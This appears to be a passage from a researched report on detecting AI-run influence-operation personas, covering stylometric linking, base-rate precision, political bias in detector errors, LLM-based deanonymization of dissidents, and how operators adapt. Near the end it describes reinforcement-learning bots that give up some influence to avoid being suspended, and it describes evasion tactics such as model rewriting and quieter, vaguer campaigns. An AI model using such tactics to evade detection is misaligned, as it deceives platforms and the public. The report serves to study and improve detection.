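The other test used conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim, mostly on Bluesky, with some on Truth Social and WhatsApp. In 471 pairs of conversations, the same account took part in both. White and colleagues recombined these conversations into 471 pairs from different accounts, so that both groups had the same amount of text from each platform. The AUC was 0.96 on the original messages and 0.81 after they removed messages that appeared in both conversations of a pair, although their summary of findings gives the second figure as 0.87.

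Removing the copied messages made this a better test of whether the cross-encoder can recognise an agent without them. An investigator should keep them, since a long passage that appears in two accounts' conversations can be strong evidence of a link. A match in this test meant only that the same account took part. Some of the scammers may have been people, and nobody outside the scams knew which accounts shared instructions.

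### What does not carry over to political replies

In the main experiment, the detective chose the subject and kept the conversation going. An investigator reading a political thread sees only what an account wrote to other people, and two suspicious accounts may never have answered the same post. The investigator could reply to both with the same question, but would have to wait for an answer and might alert the operator. If the investigator compared existing replies instead, differences in topic would again cause errors.

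When White and colleagues trained the cross-encoder on 59 topics and tested it on 11 others, its performance fell by less than 0.03. This shows that it can handle unfamiliar topics when both conversations are about the same one. They did not test pairs of conversations on different topics, such as a hotel booking and a broken heater, which would be closer to comparing accounts across political threads.

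None of the prompts gave the agent a political position or an invented biography. Accounts with opposing ideologies, like Olejnik's personas, would be easier to separate, but an operation may give all its personas the same opinion.

The largest gap is that the main test included no human writers. Every false match was between two prompts on one model, but most pairs of accounts in a real thread would be two people, or a person and a persona. Many of those pairs might be easy to reject because people do not share a model's habits. But the cross-encoder was not trained on human pairs, and it might mistake two people who make the same argument for one agent. Its false positive rate on the data-centre campaigner and her neighbours is unknown.

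A closer test would use short political replies and also compare real campaigners with each other and with personas. Researchers could then report separately how often the method wrongly links two people and how often it wrongly links two personas.

### Evidence from working hours

When more text adds nothing new, an investigator can look for evidence outside the text. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026), Tian and Rizoiu studied when accounts posted and whether each action was a post, a reply or a repost, ignoring what the accounts wrote. They call this pattern a production signature, and their theory is that an operation can change its personas more easily than its working routine.

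A classifier trained on Twitter accounts run by the Internet Research Agency had an AUC of 0.938 on the agency's Reddit accounts, without any labelled Reddit examples. With the hours of posting as its only input, it had an AUC of 0.924, because the accounts posted during Moscow office hours on both platforms. A classifier that used the meaning of the posts had an AUC of 0.98 on Reddit when trained there, but 0.81 when trained on Twitter.

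This helps to find accounts that look like part of an operation, but not to establish which operation runs them. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on the order and spacing of actions in four operations. Each model separated accounts in the other operations from ordinary users with an AUC of at least 0.96. But the models trained on Iranian and Venezuelan accounts gave higher scores to the Russian accounts than to the accounts they were trained on. Classifiers were much better at telling two operations apart when trained on labelled accounts from both, which an investigator facing a new operation would not have.

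Individual accounts were even harder to connect. Tian and Rizoiu found six usable pairs of accounts with the same username on Twitter and Reddit. The paired accounts were no more alike in timing and actions than randomly matched accounts. Six pairs are too few to rule out a useful signal, but the result does not support linking two accounts by their daily routines.

Comparing when accounts post may work better. Tian and Rizoiu studied 23 Telegram channels that were mostly connected by forwarding posts from the same sources. They measured how much the channels' original posts clustered in ten-minute periods, where a score of 1 means no more than their weekly routines would produce. The group scored 1.48, compared with about 1.11 for similar political channels. But a group of cryptocurrency advertisers also scored 1.48, and news outlets can publish within minutes of one another because they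 are covering the same event.

The labelled accounts date from 2007 to 2020, before operators could use today's language models for this work. Fully automated personas can publish replies at any hour, but operators who prompt a model and post the results by hand might still post during office hours.

Similar posting times could strengthen a link based on writing if the two kinds of evidence are independent. Likelihood ratios of 5 from the writing and 4 from the timing would then multiply to 20. But if two campaigners follow the same local news page, a story about a planned data centre may prompt both to post the same complaint within minutes. Multiplying the ratios would count their shared reaction twice.

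## What happens when the signal is applied to a whole platform

An investigator with two suspicious accounts makes one comparison, but a platform searching all its accounts for shared instructions has to compare every pair. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. Nearly all of these pairs are unrelated, so even a small error rate produces many false links.

### Twenty personas among a thousand accounts

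Suppose that 1,000 accounts take part in a debate about electricity prices, and 20 of them run on the same persona instructions. The number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

and the personas account for 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 of them. So 2% of the accounts are personas, but only 0.04% of the pairs are true matches. With fifty conversations per agent, the cross-encoder built by White and colleagues found 76.1% of true matches and wrongly linked 7.3% of other pairs. At those rates, the platform would get about 145 true links and 36,400 false ones. Its precision, the share of links that are correct, would be about 0.4%.

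For half the links to be correct, the method could make only about 145 mistakes among 499,310 unrelated pairs. That is a false positive rate of 0.03%, or one in 3,450, which is about 250 times lower than the reported rate. A rate this low would also be hard to measure, because the test set that White and colleagues used had 4,200 pairs from different agents, and a method this accurate would make about one mistake across all of them.

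Precision improves quickly when other evidence narrows the search. In the second row below, the search starts from one account already known to be a persona. The third row assumes that another clue, such as a shared network of followers, has produced a shortlist of 60 accounts that includes 18 of the 20 personas.

| Accounts compared | True matches | True links found | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
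| Every pair among 1,000 | 190 | 145 | 36,400 | 0.4% |
| One known persona with the other 999 | 19 | 14 | 72 | 17% |
| Every pair on a shortlist of 60 | 153 | 116 | 118 | 50% |

The last row may overstate precision, because the 42 real people on such a shortlist would probably resemble the personas more than most people do. If the false positive rate doubled for them, precision would fall to about a third.

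A platform could also look for groups of linked accounts instead of judging each link alone. If errors fell at random, 20 ordinary accounts would have about 14 false links among their 190 pairs, while the personas would have 145 true ones. A program searching for densely linked groups would find the personas easily, even though more than 99% of individual links were false. But real campaigners who share the same facts and grievances could also form a dense group.

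### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested what happens when a campaign hides among real channels that resemble one another. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. To their copy of the data, they added invented channels with posts written by Qwen2.5 72B. Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. It also promoted the campaign's fictional claims four times a day, or once a day in the quiet campaigns. In the persona campaigns, each channel restated the claim in the style it imitated.

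Their most successful detector converted posts into vectors and counted how often two channels published posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours of each other, adjusting for how much each channel posted. It measures similarity of meaning, not style, so its results are not direct evidence about stylometry, but they show how a detector with a high AUC can be useless to the person reading its output.

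The table gives results for campaigns of ten channels that spread their posts over several hours. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each campaign channel's rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.05 here.

| Campaign | AUC, identical text | AUC, meaning | Average precision, meaning | Precision in top ten, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, four posts a day | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
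| Personas, four a day | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Personas with vaguer claims, four a day | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrases with vaguer claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Personas with vaguer claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

In the quiet persona campaign, despite the AUC of 0.87, about 25 real channels outscored a typical campaign channel and filled the top of the list. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no campaign channels, and would have done about as well by picking ten at random.

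### Which political groups bear the errors

To catch eight of the ten channels in the quiet persona campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. It wrongly flagged 30% of real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 29% of those that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, compared with 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones.

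A detector based on shared wording had a different bias. In tests on the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war, it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The data included only eight Israeli channels, so 62.5% is about five channels. Still, a platform could not correct the bias with a fixed allowance for one political side, because which side is flagged more often depends on the detector and possibly on the news.

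Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the errors to real channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another. Such clustering would undermine a search for densely linked groups of personas.

In a separate test that comes closer to stylometry, a classifier using character n-grams distinguished real posts from posts the model had written in the voices of the same channels, with an AUC of 0.96. The same test distinguished real posts from earlier real posts with an AUC of about 0.66, so changes in subject probably explain part of the result. The model-written posts came from a simulation of the whole network, not from the planted campaigns, so it remains untested whether style would have exposed the quiet personas.

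The simulation also suggests that detection may be less reliable on platforms where many people write with a model's help. The same model wrote for 100 simulated channels, and their median score for similarity of meaning was about 40 times that of the real channels. The detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, even for a campaign posting four times a day, which the detector had identified perfectly in the real data. In one condition, 11 of the roughly 65 channels wrongly flagged were simulated channels that had repeated the campaign's claims after reading them. On a real platform, those would be people the campaign had persuaded.

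### Russian trolls who write like ordinary Americans

The language of real operations also overlaps with that of honest political speech. In *Framing Influence*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, Feehan (2026) analysed 3,168 English-language Twitter accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency. Feehan trained a classifier to sort American accounts into politicians, politically engaged users and random users by their moral language, emotional words and partisan terms. The classifier placed about 56% of the Russian accounts with the random users, 43% with the engaged users and only 2% with the politicians. Roughly 12% of Russian tweets contained a partisan term, compared with 9% of engaged Americans' tweets and 15% of politicians' tweets. A filter based on partisan terms would therefore catch many Americans.

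Feehan then tested whether a platform could use the classifier's scores to find Russian accounts. If p is the share of accounts that are Russian, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

Precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

One score measured how much an account resembled a politician or an engaged user. At cut-offs that caught 70% to 90% of the Russian accounts, it flagged nearly all American politicians and engaged users and more than 70% of random users. Even if 1% of all accounts were Russian, less than 1% of the flagged accounts would be Russian.

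If 1% of accounts are Russian and less than 1% of flagged accounts are, the platform would do better by choosing accounts at random. Base rates alone cannot explain a result that bad. The score failed because Feehan trained the classifier to recognise kinds of Americans and included no Russian accounts in the training data. A detector built to find Russian accounts should do better.

The objection to screening also applies to a much better detector. If 1% of accounts were Russian, a detector that caught 90% of them and flagged only 5% of the others would have a precision of 15%, and if 0.1% were Russian, its precision would be under 2%. Feehan argues that platforms should not remove or demote accounts based on content alone, because most of the people affected would be engaging in lawful political speech. The US Supreme Court has also held that the First Amendment protects the right to receive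 information as well as the right to speak, which adds a legal difficulty. The dissertation recommends disclosure, attribution and limits on the reach of coordinated behaviour, none of which requires a platform to judge whether an individual message is acceptable.

Feehan studied rhetoric, not function words or sentence structure, and the accounts were active before today's language models existed. A stylometric detector might therefore separate personas from people better than these scores did, but the base rates would be just as low.

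### What style can add to other evidence

Feehan would still use language to decide which accounts deserve a closer look, alongside network ties, coordinated behaviour, technical infrastructure and the history of each account. Likelihood ratios show how much a stylistic link could contribute. At the error rates used above, the ratio for a link is

0.761 / 0.073 ≈ 10

For a random pair among the 1,000 accounts, the odds of a match are about 1 to 2,600. A link raises them to only 1 to 250, so it helps mainly when other evidence has already made a match plausible.

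The absence of a link is also informative, because it is only about a quarter as likely for a true match as for an unrelated pair. It would lower a 50% probability of a match to about 20%. An investigator could therefore use the comparison to clear accounts that were suspected because they posted at the same times.

Stronger evidence often comes from a model's provider, as it did in the OpenAI cases. A record showing that one customer had generated both accounts' replies would make comparing their styles almost unnecessary. When an operator runs a model privately, the other evidence has to come from the platform, such as login addresses and account creation dates.

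People who use the platform can also help with detection. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Combining participants' reports of suspected bots with the predictions of automated detectors detected bots better than either alone. However, only 86 participants were active, and bots held about a quarter of the accounts, a far higher share than the personas in the examples above. Native English speakers were much better at spotting bots than non-native speakers, with F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.15, so reports from the public could be biased.

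Human review cannot fix the results of an unfiltered search. If checking a link took ten minutes, one person would need about three years of full-time work to check the roughly 36,500 links from the 1,000 accounts. Reviewers would also need information that the detector lacked, because people are generally worse than trained classifiers at recognising machine-written comments and would add little by rereading the same posts.

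### The risk of unmasking dissidents

A tool that links two accounts by their writing can also connect a dissident's anonymous account to one in their own name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can identify people this way in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of each person's activity and let it search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

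In a second test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system found 45.1% of the correct accounts at 99% precision, while an older method without language models found 0.1%.

These people had made no effort to hide, so a careful dissident should be harder to find. People who revealed more were also easier to match. In a test on Reddit, the researchers split each user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users whose two profiles had only one film in common, and 48% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

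The system relies mainly on what people say about themselves, such as their jobs, cities and interests, though it can also use writing style. A combination of such facts may fit only one person in a million, which makes it far stronger evidence than a stylistic link. This could explain why the method seems to work at very low base rates. Lermen and colleagues report that if only one search in 10,000 had a match to find, the method could still identify 9% of the users who had a match, at 90% precision.

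That result is less certain than it looks because it depends on how often the method names someone when there is no correct match, which the researchers measured on 5,000 profiles. Even one such mistake would have reduced the precision to about 4%, so the method must have made none at the chosen cut-off. But it could easily make no mistakes on 5,000 profiles and still have a true error rate of one in 5,000.

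Methods that focus on style have had less success. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, gave GPT-4.1 measurements such as sentence length and vocabulary variety and asked it to identify who wrote news articles. With one suspected author and 500 samples of that person's work, its F1 score was 0.827. With no suspect, its first guess was right for only 7.8% of articles, and its top three guesses included the right author for 15.6%. The method therefore puts writers whom the authorities already suspect at greater risk than unknown writers.

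*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) searched more than 147,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. Its system made a shortlist of 2,000 reviews and had a language model compare them in small groups. Another review by the same person appeared in the system's top five in 28% of cases and in its top twenty in 44%. The study had only 25 cases, and subject matter may have helped, since reviewers tend to review papers in their own field. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which studied scientific papers, similarly found that even short texts contain clues to authorship that models can use but human reviewers cannot reliably detect.

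White and colleagues warn that persona detection could identify people by their unusual personal instructions to a chatbot. A dissident might have a chatbot rewrite every post to hide their style, and use the same instructions for work emails. A tool built to link personas could then connect the posts to the emails. The researchers recommend using their method only on commercial services and suspected large-scale abuse, and stopping if a conversation reveals private details. But a government could claim to follow that rule by calling its critics a foreign influence operation.

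Governments may also care less about precision than platforms that have to answer to their users. At the rates in the first example, a government that acted on every link would wrongly connect tens of thousands of pairs of accounts, and some of the account owners could face questioning for posts they never wrote.

### How operators may adapt

Writers can protect themselves by having a model rewrite their text. In the study of news articles, Zhang and Zhang found that rewriting guided by the agent's own analysis reduced the agent's top-three success rate from 15.6% to 1.2%. Influence operations can do the same, so any tool that protects dissidents this way may also protect personas.

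Operators would find some signals easy to remove. In the Telegram tests, detectors based on copied text, shared links or simultaneous posts each failed when a campaign lacked that feature, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that an operator can avoid these features without losing anything. Similarity of meaning was harder to avoid, because a campaign has to keep making its point. The campaigns that went undetected made vague claims and repeated them a quarter as often. At that rate, ten channels would publish 140 such posts over two weeks instead of 560.

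Running more accounts could restore the volume, but it would also create more links to find. When the number of channels in one paraphrased campaign rose from 5 to 20, the AUC of the detector based on shared wording rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Selecting only the most human-looking replies leaves fewer that make the intended argument. Having people edit the text would require the labour that the model was supposed to save.

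Software can learn to make these compromises by itself. In the experiment that La Gatta and colleagues analysed, the program controlling the bots earned rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalties when a detector suspended its accounts. It could therefore increase its total reward by giving up some influence to avoid suspension.

Detection can limit an operation even if it never finds every account, because operators have to say less to stay hidden. But trying to catch the more cautious operators also gets more real users flagged. When the Telegram detector was set to find 80% of the channels in a campaign that posted its claims four times a day, it flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. When it was set to find the same share of the quiet persona campaign, it flagged more than fifty times as many real channels.
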